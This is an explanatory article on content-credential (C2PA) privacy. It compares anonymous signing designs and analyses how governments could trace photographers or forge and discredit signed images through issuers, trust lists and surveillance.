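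The phone's built-in time authority adds another signature to each picture. Lynch and Hanna describe the one-use rule only for the keys that sign images. If a phone signed all its timestamps with the same key, unique to that phone, viewers could use that key to link its pictures.

### What Google could know

Lynch and Hanna promise that Pixel owners can use content credentials "without fear that another person or Google" could link their images to each other or to them. Paquin cites the Pixel as the example of one-use certificates and writes that such certificates don't stop the issuer from "recognizing and tracing each individual certificate".

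The two accounts agree that viewers cannot link photographs by their keys. The security chip generates each key pair from fresh random numbers, so one public key contains no information about the next. A government could compare the keys of every Pixel photograph on the internet for years without finding a match. Lynch and Hanna call linking by key "cryptographically impossible", which is fair as far as viewers are concerned.

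They disagree about Google, and Paquin is right, because the issuer sees every key that later appears in a published file. If its servers stored nothing when the request arrived, nobody can later connect a key to whoever requested it, even with a court order. If they stored the IP address, a mobile operator might be able to name the subscriber.

The mathematics therefore protects the resident from viewers, but protection from the company depends on the company's own policy. That policy is valuable, and anonymous enrolment also helps, because an issuer that broke the policy would have a phone's attestation and an internet address rather than a customer's name. But Google's promise would be more accurate if it said "will" instead of "could".

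This is the only one of Paquin's four designs that lets the resident prove today, in an ordinary validator, that an approved phone signed the picture. It suits the agency less well. The agency could run its own issuer and give its photographers one-use certificates, so that readers would see only the agency's name. But before certifying a key, the agency would normally check that the request came from one of its photographers, and it would learn which one. It could delete the record each time, but its photographers would have to trust it to do so, and a government could order it to stop.

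### BBS signatures

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, remove the need for that discipline. The issuer signs a credential containing several attributes, and the holder can later prove that the credential exists while showing only some of them. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes a single signature of constant size that covers all the attributes. The proof reveals nothing about the hidden attributes or the signature itself.

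The agency could use it as follows:

1. It signs one credential for each photographer, listing a name, a role, a country and the words "member of this agency".
2. The photographer takes a picture, and software makes a proof that reveals only the membership. The picture's hash goes into the calculation, so nobody can attach the proof to another picture.
3. A reader checks the proof with the agency's public key.

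The central step is short enough to write out. The main part of the signature is a point *A* on an elliptic curve, and the issuer has a secret number *x*. The issuer chose *A* so that

*x* · *A* = *B* − *e* · *A*

where *B* is a point calculated from the attributes and *e* is a number that the issuer picked for this credential. The holder never shows *A*. For each picture, the holder's software picks a new random number *r* and multiplies both sides by it:

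*x* · (*rA*) = *r* · (*B* − *eA*)

Readers see *rA* and the point on the right, and can use the issuer's public key to check that one is *x* times the other without learning *x*. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the point on the right comes from a credential with the revealed attributes.

Because *r* changes, *rA* is different for every picture, so viewers can't link two pictures to each other. The agency knows every member's *A*, but it can't tell who signed a picture either, even if it has kept all its records. Each of the 300 members' signatures would produce the point in the file for some value of *r*.

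This guarantee holds only if the agency uses the same public key for everybody, since a separate key for each member would identify them. Photographers must also limit what they reveal. A photographer who reveals only "member" is one of 300 candidates, or fewer if some members could not have been in the capital that day. Adding "video" and "this country" might leave two.

Some newsrooms would prefer to recognise a returning source. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), a companion draft from June, describes an optional way for a verifier to track the proofs it receives over time, so an editor could recognise a reliable source without learning their name.

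C2PA doesn't accept BBS signatures. Paquin suggests it could accept them through a version of the X.509 format that supports them or a rule that allows other kinds of credential to sign a manifest. Putting a BBS credential in an identity assertion isn't enough, because the device would still sign the claim with its X.509 certificate, which could identify the person the BBS proof had hidden.

In Paquin's small prototype, a demonstration issuer signs a toy credential, the holder binds it to the hash of a C2PA file, and a verifier checks the revealed attributes and the binding. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but not that a phone's security chip could protect such a credential.

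This would suit the resident very well if phones could do it. The phone maker would check the phone once and give it a credential showing that it is genuine. The phone could then sign any number of pictures offline, and the maker would not be able to recognise them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs over ordinary certificates

Paquin's other highly private design changes neither the phone nor the issuer. The phone signs with an ordinary X.509 certificate. Somebody who has the signed file then replaces the certificate and signature with a zero-knowledge proof, in which they become the hidden value. Anyone can check from the proof that:

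1. Nobody has modified the file.
2. The signer's certificate was valid when somebody made the anonymous version.
3. The issuer is trusted.

The proof hides the certificate's serial number, public key, issuer's signature and validity period. If an issuer starts each validity period at the second it creates the certificate, that start time could single out one certificate among millions.

Paquin's earlier draft required the certificate to have been valid at signing. Under the newer wording, a newsroom that received the balcony photograph after the certificate expired could not make the proof. The earlier wording avoids this problem but requires a trustworthy signing time, which a phone's own clock can't supply.

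The earlier draft always showed the issuer's name. Paquin now also allows a proof that hides the name and shows only that the issuer belongs to a trusted group. The agency would want its name to show so that readers know a member took the picture. The resident might prefer the group proof, since naming Google reveals that the phone was probably a Pixel. But with a group proof, readers could not single out pictures from a faulty model such as the Nikon Z6 III.

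The published file contains no certificate for the issuer to recognise. This protection is mathematical, but it covers only the anonymous version. The original still contains the certificate, and anyone who gets it from the newsroom's archive can take it to the issuer. With a BBS signature, no such original exists because the signature is anonymous from the start.

The signer's privacy therefore depends on who makes the proof. If the resident makes it before sending the file, the newsroom never receives the certificate. The agency could give its 300 members ordinary certificates and ask them to do the same. It would then learn only that one of them had signed, but if it made the proofs itself, it would see every name first. The same applies to the whistleblower in another of Paquin's scenarios, who signs secret recordings with a credential from an employer and doesn't want the employer to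 know.

Paquin's second prototype converts a conventionally signed file into an anonymous variant, with a proof tied to the file's bytes and the signer's issuer. The original signing follows the C2PA standard completely, but the anonymous manifest doesn't. It uses a custom assertion and a signature algorithm that C2PA doesn't include, so today's validators can't check it. The earlier draft reported that early experiments suggested the approach would be practical, and that the details needed more work.

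Dziembowski and colleagues give more exact figures for a similar proof, which VIMz offers as an option. Camera makers and trusted authorities would mix each approved public key with a random number, combine the results in a hash tree and publish the hash at the top, *R*. The prover then shows that they know a signature *σ*, a public key *pk*, a random number *n* and a path through the tree *p* for which

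Verify(*h*, *σ*, *pk*) = 1  and  Open(*pk*, *n*, *p*, *R*) = 1

Here *h* is the hash of the original picture, which readers can see. The left equation means that the key signed the picture, and the right one means that the key is in the tree. With about a million keys, the tree has 20 levels, so the path is short. Dziembowski and colleagues cite benchmarks from a software library in which the proof took four seconds to generate on a mid-range laptop, was about 2 KB and took 0.3 seconds to check. Generating it is much quicker than proving an edit because the calculation uses the picture's hash, not its pixels.

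The resident would be one of a million possible signers, at least until the police narrowed the list by the square and the time of the recording. But the tree suits phones that keep the same key. A maker that issued a new key for every picture, as Google does, would have to keep adding keys and publishing new trees.

These proofs hide the signer and leave the rest of the manifest unchanged. Awan and Collomosse's location proof hides the location assertion but not the signer. A newsroom would need both to show that a certified phone took a picture somewhere in the capital without revealing which phone or exactly where.

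### An app that uses the idea

ZCAM, an iPhone camera app from the cryptography company Succinct, already offers a proof of this kind. According to Succinct's *Architecture*, the app stores two keys in the phone's security chip. One signs the photo's hash, and Apple's attestation service confirms that the app created this key in genuine hardware. The other signs the C2PA manifest.

The manifest initially contains the signature and Apple's attestation in readable form. If the user asks for more privacy, a zero-knowledge proof replaces both. According to Succinct's *ZK Proof Details*, the proof shows that the photo matches its manifest, that the attestation comes from Apple and that the attested key signed the photo. Only the proof, the photo's hash and Apple's top-level certificate are public.

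The app would help the resident less than this suggests. It sends the uncropped photo to an outside network of computers that makes the proof, so the picture leaves the phone, and nobody can make the proof during an internet shutdown. Any crop or edit breaks the check, according to Succinct's *FAQs*, so the newsroom couldn't remove the railing or cover the faces. The app also signs the manifest with a key that it generates or loads when it starts. If that key is the same each time, viewers can use it to link the pictures despite the proof.

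Succinct's *Privacy* calls the app "pseudonymous by design" and says it has no accounts. Succinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), by contrast, covers the data collected when someone creates a ZCAM account, including the phone's make and model. The policy promises never to collect IP addresses or locations, but it allows Succinct to share limited data with law enforcement where required. Guibas's *Introducing ZCAM*, the company's launch post, describes the code offered to other developers as "unaudited and not production-ready".

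### Group signatures

The crudest way to hide which camera signed a picture is to give many cameras the same signing key. But *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) points out that one hacked camera then makes many devices and pictures untrustworthy.

In a group signature scheme, each member has a different private key, but a single public key verifies all their signatures, so a reader learns only that somebody in the group signed. A group manager admits members and can remove them. *CACTI* (2020), a paper on sparing web users from captchas, describes the usual version, in which the manager can also identify who made any particular signature.

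That power defeats the purpose for the news agency. As manager, the agency could identify the photographer, and a government that knew this could force it to. A phone maker acting as manager could identify the resident's phone. Here the issuer's ability to trace is part of the mathematics, so a promise about logs would not remove it.

Direct anonymous attestation is a version without that power. According to *Scrappy* (2023), a paper on limiting how often people use online services while protecting their privacy, neither the manager nor another member can connect a signature to its signer. Nor can anyone feasibly tell whether signatures made for two different verifiers came from the same signer. Anyone can verify a published photograph, so a camera version would also have to prevent a single viewer from telling whether different signatures came from the same signer.

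Intel's SGX hardware used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID to prove that it was genuine. But no published camera design seems to use either kind of signature, and C2PA's signing rules don't allow them.

### The Birthmark Standard

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) splits the information between organisations so that no single organisation can identify the photographer. It also stores the evidence on a ledger instead of in the file.

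No two camera sensors respond to light in exactly the same way, and makers of professional cameras measure the differences during production so that the camera can correct for them. Ryan uses a hash of this correction map as the camera's fingerprint, and the maker keeps a database of the fingerprints of genuine cameras. Phones have no such map, so an app would take 20 pictures when the owner first opened it, generate a key pair using the sensor's noise as a source of randomness, and then delete the noise pattern.

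When somebody takes a picture, the system works as follows:

1. The camera encrypts its fingerprint with a key that it shares with many other cameras. It sends the result and the picture's hash to two servers run by different organisations.
2. Each server passes the encrypted fingerprint to the camera's maker but keeps back the picture's hash.
3. The maker decrypts the fingerprint, checks that it is in the database and signs an approval.
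4. Once both servers have an approval, the picture's hash goes onto the ledger, with the time rounded to ten minutes.

To check a picture, a viewer hashes it and looks for the hash on the ledger. Ryan wants journalism bodies, fact-checking networks and press freedom groups to run the ledger, because a company's commercial interests might one day conflict with the public's. Neither the camera's maker nor the servers could link a picture to its camera on their own, since the maker would know only the camera and the servers only the picture.

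The advertised anonymity set of more than 1,000 devices comes from the shared encryption keys. It is meant to hide the camera from the servers, but it does not hide the fingerprint from the maker, who decrypts it. The figure is also an assumption, since each maker would choose its own number.

The published design seems to leak more than Ryan intends. The maker receives a hash of the whole record, and the ledger later publishes the record's contents, so the maker could apparently match a picture to a fingerprint, which the separation should prevent. The servers check a signature made with the camera's own key, so they could recognise a returning camera even if many others shared its encryption key. To identify the resident from a fingerprint, a government would still need the maker's production records and then a record of the sale.

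Ryan checked the design with ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical description of a protocol. The abstract claims proofs that camera makers can't link a camera to its pictures and that readers of the ledger can't identify cameras. The published code covers only the first claim, while the second is supported by a proof sketch. The code models the attacker as a network eavesdropper without access to the maker's key or its private connection to the server, and the analysis assumes that the maker and server don't cooperate. The code also omits the hash of the record. The analysis therefore shows that an outsider couldn't tell which of two secret pictures a camera had taken, but it doesn't establish what a curious maker could find out.

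Ryan built a prototype with a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and a camera sensor. The advertised speeds are under 0.1 seconds of extra work for the camera and under half a second for a check, but these are projections from benchmarks of the components. Ryan describes forming the coalition of journalism bodies that would run the ledger as a remaining challenge.

The ledger would help when a social media platform strips the manifest, but less often than Ryan claims. It stores an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the pixels, which stops matching once a platform compresses the picture. The agency would gain little, because a ledger entry shows that a registered camera took the picture but doesn't show membership.

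### How the designs compare

Of these designs, only one-use certificates would let the resident show the public, with ordinary software, that an approved phone signed the picture, without linking it to the holiday photo. The agency does not have that option yet. Proofs over ordinary certificates come closest to what it wants, because it could issue the certificates now and only the validators would have to change.

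| Design | Can viewers link two files? | Can the issuer trace a file? | What the signer can prove | Does C2PA accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Possession of a key | Yes, but the signer is not on the trust list |
| One-use certificate (Pixel 10) | Not by the signing key | Yes, if it keeps records | A certified app on a genuine phone signed the file | Yes |
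| BBS signature | No | No | Any attribute the issuer certified | No |
| Proof over an ordinary certificate | No | Only with the original file | A trusted issuer certified the signer | The signing, but not the anonymous version |
| Proof that a key is in an approved set (Dziembowski and colleagues) | No | Only with the original signature | An approved key signed the picture | No |
| ZCAM with proof | Possibly, by the key that signs the manifest | Not from the proof | An attested iPhone app signed the file | The manifest, but the proof needs Succinct's software |
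| Ordinary group signature | No | Yes, the manager can | Membership of the group | No |
| Direct anonymous attestation | Not across different verifiers | No | Membership of the group | No |
| Birthmark Standard | Not from the ledger | Apparently, by the camera maker | A registered camera took the picture | No, it is a separate system |

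## How a government could identify the witness

Even if the signer's key is hidden, the police can still examine the picture itself and pursue the companies and people who handled the file. There seems to be no public case of a government tracing a witness through a content credential, so what is known about that danger comes mainly from analyses of how it could happen, chiefly by the human rights group WITNESS.

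### Stories about people whom credentials expose

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* came out in July 2026 alongside a research paper containing the technical analysis. The report centers on seven fictional "adversarial scenarios" about people such as journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers.

In the story of the documentary filmmaker, a default setting exposes her. Her production software writes her account details into every file as an identity assertion, and she has never opened the advanced panel where she could turn this off. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, then sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad with her name in the file.

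In the story that Masnick found perhaps the most terrifying, the file contains no name. A human rights organisation documents war crimes and takes great care to protect its staff. In safer countries it signs its work openly because tribunals and monitoring bodies value that, and its public archive therefore shows which recording tool it uses. Its footage from the conflict zone goes to a monitoring body and becomes partly public, carrying the same tool's signature. A government finds the match through services that index manifests, and it already knows that the organisation works in the area. The anonymity set is everyone who used that tool in that region at that time, which WITNESS calls "small enough to matter".

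A government would find it much harder to identify a witness who used a popular phone this way, because the signature would name an app that many people use. Witnesses who use the specialised capture apps that human rights groups have built are easier to identify, because fewer people use those apps. This method also depends on the manifest surviving and on somebody having indexed it.

Masnick summarises three more of the stories. In one, a government passes an "anti-disinformation" law with provenance requirements, then uses them to find a reporter who exposed its wrongdoing. In another, a local outlet works with a foreign partner to hide its part in an investigation, but the credentials reveal its involvement. In the third, provenance rules expose an anonymous video maker despite his precautions. Phillips (2026), in *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, describes another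 story, in which someone misses out on a role because they verified online content that a government objected to on ideological grounds.

A government can also piece together identifying information over time. WITNESS gives the example of a state that scrapes a manifest database and maps an activist photographer's movements from months of published work, none of it sensitive on its own. One-use certificates would stop the state from connecting the files by key, but it could still connect them if the photographer published them all under one name.

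Stories like these show which weaknesses could combine, but they don't show how often that happens. WITNESS still considers provenance a key tool for restoring trust. *Trustworthy by Design*, its account of the report's launch in Geneva, argues that technical standards are not enough and that governance, accountability and human rights safeguards need to be in place while the system is still taking shape.

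### How C2PA rated the dangers

C2PA had already assessed many of the same dangers. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) explains that WITNESS led that work too, as co-chair of C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force. So the two documents don't independently confirm each other.

The task force adapted a harms framework from Microsoft and a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy, and WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. C2PA (2024) lists the resulting 38 potential harms and rates each on severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate effect on vulnerable groups. The five below matter most to the balcony resident.

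| Potential harm | Severity | Scale | Likelihood | Frequency | Effect on vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options for anonymity and pseudonymity | High | Moderate-high | High | Moderate-high | High |
| Laws that force journalists to identify themselves | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
| Broad searches of provenance data, such as by location | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
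| States using manifest databases to track people or enforce restrictive laws | High | Moderate | Low-moderate | Moderate | High |
| Real-name systems that connect a person to their movements | High | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |

The task force decided the ratings through an internal process, so they are informed opinions rather than measurements. They also date from June 2024, more than a year before the Pixel 10 put signing into an ordinary phone.

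C2PA thought accidents more likely than deliberate abuse by a state. It gave a high likelihood to only one of the five entries, the one on anonymity, which concerns accidental disclosure, such as when an activist unknowingly includes a location and then becomes a target. The location search worried C2PA because journalists are expected to want it too. An editor looking for other recordings of the shooting would search a database for everything signed near the square that afternoon, and the police would run the same search.

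Most of C2PA's remedies are non-binding guidance, and Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory point out that a company could even cite that guidance to suggest it had already dealt with human rights concerns. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* proposes responding to hostile laws by lobbying for legislation that avoids misuse, which might work in a democracy but would do little for the resident.

### What each company or newsroom could hand over

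A government can get records in three ways. A court order usually covers one file or one customer. A hack can yield all the records at once. A company that wants to please the government can quietly answer its questions for years.

If a phone keeps one certificate for a long time, the issuer only has to look up the certificate's serial number to identify the phone. If a Nikon owner registered for a certificate, the record might also include the owner's name. If an issuer of one-use certificates has kept no records, it has nothing to hand over, but a court might order it to start keeping them.

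The phone maker knows which parts went into which phone. Gregory explains that for Apple's Reference Image, a factory record ties each sensor to the security chip in the same handset. Finished pictures carry a shared Apple signature that conceals which phone took them, and the system doesn't need a location. But the "digital negative" on the phone has a signature specific to the device. After the owner develops it, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner recovers it. Police who seize the phone during those 30 days could connect the picture to that phone's sensor. The Reference Image also keeps whatever the owner has edited out of the ordinary photo, so a neighbour's face that a resident had erased would still be on the phone.

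Research designs face the same difficulty. *Semantic Non-Assembly* states that no part of its system keeps device identifiers. But it also states that device identity "requires additional access to the credential validator's internal records", meaning the records of the party that checks the camera's credentials. If those records can reveal a device's identity, then part of the system does keep it.

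The maker of an editing program may hold the customer's name, email address and payment details. If the program contacts a server during signing to get a timestamp, check a certificate or store the manifest in a database, that server can record the device, its approximate location and the time, and link them to the file. WITNESS objects that the C2PA specifications give the person signing no way to refuse this or even learn about it. A resident who brightened the picture in a cloud editor would also have given the company the uncropped version.

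A manifest database can undo the newsroom's precautions if the resident's software saved the phone's manifest there. WITNESS's slides, *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, show how someone with a copy of the picture that has no manifest could recover it by searching for the picture's appearance. If the search is open to the public, a government doesn't need a court order to use it. With an order, it could also obtain whatever the operator keeps private, and C2PA's assessment mentions "bad actors" demanding such information.

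Checking a picture can also leave a trail. Depending on the validator, the viewer's device may contact an outside server, which can log the device's address, the time and the picture. The resident would naturally want to see whether the published photograph still passes. If they checked it from the flat minutes after publication, before many other people had looked, the log entry would be useful to an investigator.

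Social media platforms protect the resident from some of this by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, describes credentials as opt-in and "stripped by screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths". Credentials are no longer opt-in on the Pixel 10, which signs every JPEG. The survey presents stripping as a weakness of the technology, but stripping also keeps the police from reading the manifest in a copy they find online. The platform itself received the complete file first. It may not keep the original, but it will usually know the account, the internet address and perhaps a phone number.

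The newsroom probably holds the most identifying information, including the untouched original, the messages that came with it and often the witness's name. The news agency in Paquin's scenario prefers never to learn the name.

### What governments and their suppliers have already done

In October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Targeted Surveillance* showed that spyware made by the company Candiru had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The spyware arrived through targeted advertisements and was "zero-click", meaning that victims didn't have to open or press anything. Citizen Lab calls this the first public confirmation of that method. Such spyware could steal sources' files from a newsroom, however well the sources had signed them.

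Police also have lawful access to many phones. *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack* (Pfefferkorn, 2021) describes software that law enforcement agencies widely use, made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, which extracts the data from a phone in custody and produces a report on it. On the resident's phone, such a tool might find the original photograph, its coordinates and the conversation with the newsroom, in which case an anonymous signature would no longer protect the resident's identity.

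C2PA based its harms assessment partly on precedents from other technologies. In one, data from the dating app Grindr revealed which activists used it in places where being gay is a crime. The parallel is reasonable because the app collected the data for a harmless purpose and somebody else found another use for it. But none of C2PA's examples involves a credential that led a government to a person.

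### What the picture and the sound give away

The balcony photograph shows the square from one side and a certain height. Anyone who knows the city could use that to narrow the location down to a few buildings, and police with time to visit the flats could narrow it further. Cropping out the railing removes an obvious clue but doesn't change the perspective, so for this photograph the viewpoint may endanger the witness more than the certificate does.

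An informer in the building could identify the neighbour from the sound in the video, such as a relative calling from the kitchen, an accent or a first name. The newsroom could remove the soundtrack, but it would lose the gunfire, which is some of the best evidence in the recording.

Sending the file also leaves traces. An encrypted messaging app hides the picture from the mobile operator, but the operator can still see that a phone in a certain area was sending data. In the balcony case, the connection returned at 21:15. If the resident sent a large file at 21:16, the operator's records might show it as one of fairly few transfers from buildings around the square.

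### The noise pattern of a sensor

Every image sensor has tiny manufacturing differences that make some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others. These differences leave an invisible pattern in each picture that stays much the same for years. Forensic laboratories can compare the pattern in an anonymous picture with the one in pictures known to come from a certain camera, such as those on a suspect's social media account.

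*Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested sensor fingerprinting on more than a million Flickr pictures taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. The method matched about 97.6% of the pictures to the right camera, and it matched a picture to a wrong camera about once in 42,000 comparisons.

That error rate makes the method much better at confirming a suspicion than at searching a population. If the police had pictures from 500 people who live near the square, they would expect about 0.01 false matches, so a match would be strong evidence. If they compared the photograph with pictures from 5 million phones, they would expect about 120 false matches and would need other evidence to choose among them.

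The results are less dependable for recent phones. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2021), in *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification*, compared more than 240,000 pairs of pictures from 54 smartphone models. Many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei phones produced patterns that resembled those of other phones of the same model, so the method could identify the wrong owner. They suspected the heavy processing that modern phones apply to pictures but couldn't pin down the cause. This does little to protect the resident, since police who want a culprit may accept a false match.

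No signature scheme removes the pattern, because it is in the pixels. Zero-knowledge proofs of editing may even help to preserve it. A crop that the newsroom can prove is exact keeps every remaining pixel as the phone recorded it, whereas a small, heavily compressed copy for the web loses much of the fine detail. A laboratory working for the police could therefore find the pattern more easily in the provable crop.

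### Laws that require provenance data

California went further than most governments when it amended its AI Transparency Act in 2025. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must, by default, record the manufacturer, the device's model and version, and the time and date, though owners can turn this off. In the invented example of the 1,000 phones, the model narrowed the search the most, so this default would make a witness who never opened the settings easier to identify.

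The act separates two kinds of data. "Personal provenance data" contains personal information, or unique information about a device or service that somebody could reasonably link to a particular user. "System provenance data" contains details that nobody could reasonably link to a particular user, such as the type of device. The act requires large AI companies to offer public detection tools, which may show system data but not personal data.

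A content credential can't be neatly separated into system and personal provenance data. From January 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures that follow established standards. But a C2PA signature comes with a certificate, and a certificate that belongs to one phone appears to be personal provenance data. A platform that keeps the signature so that viewers can check it would therefore pass on information that can identify the phone's owner, unless the phone uses one-use certificates. Witnesses would also lose some of the accidental protection they get when platforms strip this data. A platform could still hide personal details in its own display, but foreign police who have the file could read them with their own validator and would have no reason to respect the distinction between system and personal data.

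Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary photograph of a real shooting, but companies often use C2PA to comply, so the law spreads that technology into the software that photographers use.

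WITNESS worries that a well-meaning regulator could make credentials compulsory without understanding what they can reveal. It is less worried about a tyrant designing a surveillance law. A government could also require journalists to register their identity with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. WITNESS notes that this would need no change to the C2PA specifications, which allow mandatory identity assertions because some uses of them are legitimate. C2PA's assessment cites existing laws that make journalists register their identity on social media, and a provenance requirement would be a small addition to such a law.

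No state seems to require a camera's credential to include the photographer's real name. China comes closest, with rules that cover AI-made content. Since September 2025, it has required hidden labels that identify the service provider and give the content a number. Earlier rules require these providers to check their users' real identities, so an official who reads the label knows which company to ask for the user's name. If both rules were extended to camera apps, officials could trace any photograph the apps sign in the same way.

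Other governments mostly encourage the technology. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from several countries, promotes the wide use of content credentials as a response to fake media.

### What credentials add to existing surveillance

A sceptic could say that this worry is misplaced because a government can find the resident without C2PA. It can order location data from mobile operators, search the flats, press informers and extract the contents of phones. It can also buy spyware. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that sellers describe spyware with phrases such as "remote data extraction", and that the spyware maker NSO Group was lead sponsor of the surveillance trade fair ISS World Europe in 2023. Most photographs also have no credential to exploit. Castellanos and Santos, who both work for WITNESS, accept in *Do We Need a Right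 to Reality?* (2026) that most content still carries no provenance data.

The sceptic is largely right about the balcony photograph. The viewpoint reveals the building, everyone knows the hour, and a Pixel's one-use certificate would add little except the exact second. But if the resident had gone down to the street and photographed a wounded man against a bare wall, the picture would show neither the city nor the photographer's position. The police's only lead might then be a location in the manifest, or a certificate that also appears on a holiday photo with a name under it.

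Credentials also make witnesses easier to look for. Searching forty flats takes officers and a reason to choose that building, and spyware costs money and can be discovered, as it was at Al Jazeera. One computer can compare the certificates in a million published files without the photographers ever finding out. A government could use this method to identify exiles living abroad, whose relatives it can still arrest. It could also do so years later, using files that people signed when they had nothing to fear.

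## How a government could fake a record or discredit a true one

A government that cannot find the balcony resident can still attack the photograph. It could publish a fake picture of protesters firing first, with a valid credential, or try to make the real photograph look fake. It could also argue that nobody should trust recordings without credentials, such as the neighbour's video.

### What a state can do that a hobbyist cannot

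Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign a fake by exploiting a fault in its firmware. A state could search for similar faults with a much larger budget, and it also has legal power over companies. A court could order a camera maker in its territory to hand over signing keys, or to supply firmware that signs whatever officials provide. It could also order a certificate issuer to certify keys for cameras that don't exist. The signatures would be mathematically valid, and the law might forbid the company to disclose the order.

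C2PA's security guidance covers stolen keys, misuse of signing software, and an issuer that gives a signing key to a malicious party. It acknowledges that the resulting false manifests would pass validation until somebody revoked the credential. The guidance assumes that attackers start without any private keys and may try to get them through "exploitation techniques". Its list of assumptions doesn't mention an attacker who can order a company to cooperate.

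Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has already done this. In their 2026 summary, Golaszewski and colleagues illustrate Horshack's fake and forgeries they made themselves by altering files, and they attribute none to a state. This is weak evidence that no government has done it, because a fake signed with a genuine key under a secret order would look like any other signed picture.

A state's news agency could, without forging anything, use approved software to sign a misleading account of a picture under its own name. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports that joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies acknowledges this limit of C2PA. Readers who distrust the agency could discount its signature, but they would have no such warning if a fake carried the signature of a popular phone.

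### Who decides which issuers to trust

A false credential passes all of a validator's checks only if its certificate leads to an issuer that the validator accepts. C2PA's Steering Committee governs its trust list of issuers, and a Conformance Task Force administers the programme behind the list, according to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). That source is a machine-written summary of a talk by Scott Perry, who checked the summary and had helped C2PA design the programme.

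The list is open to any certificate authority that meets C2PA's policy, apparently including a state-owned one. C2PA says its requirements match or exceed the industry's best practices. Applicants fill in a form, go through a review and sign a legal agreement that provides for mediation and dispute resolution. At the launch in 2025, participants vouched for their own compliance. Perry said C2PA lacked "the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable" for meeting the specification, and that independent checks would come later.

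An issuer on the list may certify only products that have passed C2PA's evaluation. According to C2PA, a product may also have to supply fresh evidence from its hardware when it requests a certificate. These requirements make it harder for a state to register a fake camera with an honest issuer, but they give little protection against an issuer that follows the state's orders, because the issuer checks the evidence itself.

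Before its official trust list, C2PA ran an interim one, which it froze on 1 January 2026. It announced that it would not add to or update the list, and that content signed while an interim certificate was valid would always count as valid under the older rules. The Content Authenticity Initiative reported in early 2026 that C2PA's public Verify tool still relied on the frozen list. If C2PA applied the freeze literally, it could not remove an issuer that misbehaved, although it might well make an exception.

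A government that C2PA turned away could publish its own list of trusted issuers. Under version 2.3 of the specification, validators must include the issuers on C2PA's list but may accept others, and C2PA recommends that they let users add issuers or choose lists that outside parties maintain. A government could require phones and browsers sold in the country to accept its national issuer. Validators abroad would not recognise the signer of a fake picture signed this way, but that would hardly matter if the government mainly wanted to convince its own citizens.

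Lists of accepted certificate issuers already disagree in commercial use. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) found that BytePlus, a business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, signs AI-generated videos with a certificate that leads to an authority on Mozilla's list for email but not on C2PA's. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if its signature is verified and "trusted" if the signer also leads to an accepted issuer. Validators using different lists could therefore label the same BytePlus video "trusted" or only "valid", and few viewers would know the difference.

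### When an issuer misbehaves

Issuers revoke the certificates they have given out, so revocation is little use when the issuer itself can't be trusted. C2PA's security guidance says the issuer's top certificate may then have to be removed from the trust list. That would invalidate every manifest that depends on it. If the issuer served a popular phone brand, the balcony photograph would fail verification along with the fakes.

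As a gentler option, the specification lets a trust list entry include a date after which validators stop trusting the issuer. A validator compares this date with the trusted timestamp on the file, or with the current date if there is no timestamp. If C2PA set the cut-off at 1 March, validators would still trust a picture timestamped in February, but from 2 March they would no longer trust one without a timestamp, even if the phone had signed it years earlier.

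The cut-off works only if C2PA can find out when the abuse began and the timestamps are accurate. If the government controlled a time authority as well as an issuer, it could sign a fake in April and timestamp it February. To do this, it would need a place on both of C2PA's trust lists.

### How a validator learns that a certificate is no longer good

Even a perfectly run issuer can only announce that it has withdrawn a certificate, and the announcement protects readers only if their validators check for it. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), a paper on certificate systems, describes two established methods for announcing withdrawals. An issuer can publish a certificate revocation list, a signed, downloadable file of all the certificates it has withdrawn. The list takes up storage and can be days out of date. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), software queries a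 server about a single certificate and receives the status "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This takes almost no storage but needs an internet connection.

Someone who downloads the list tells the server only that they want the list. Someone who asks about one certificate tells the server which certificate it is, and the server also sees the time and their internet address. If a camera uses the same certificate for years, the question could concern any of its pictures. One-use certificates on a phone protect the resident from viewers, but they make an online check reveal more about the viewers, because each question identifies a single picture.

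C2PA made status queries optional because a query can disclose which file somebody is examining. But it also forbids software that creates credentials from using revocation lists, arguing that downloading a whole list for each issuer can take a long time and that a list may be too large to store inside a picture.

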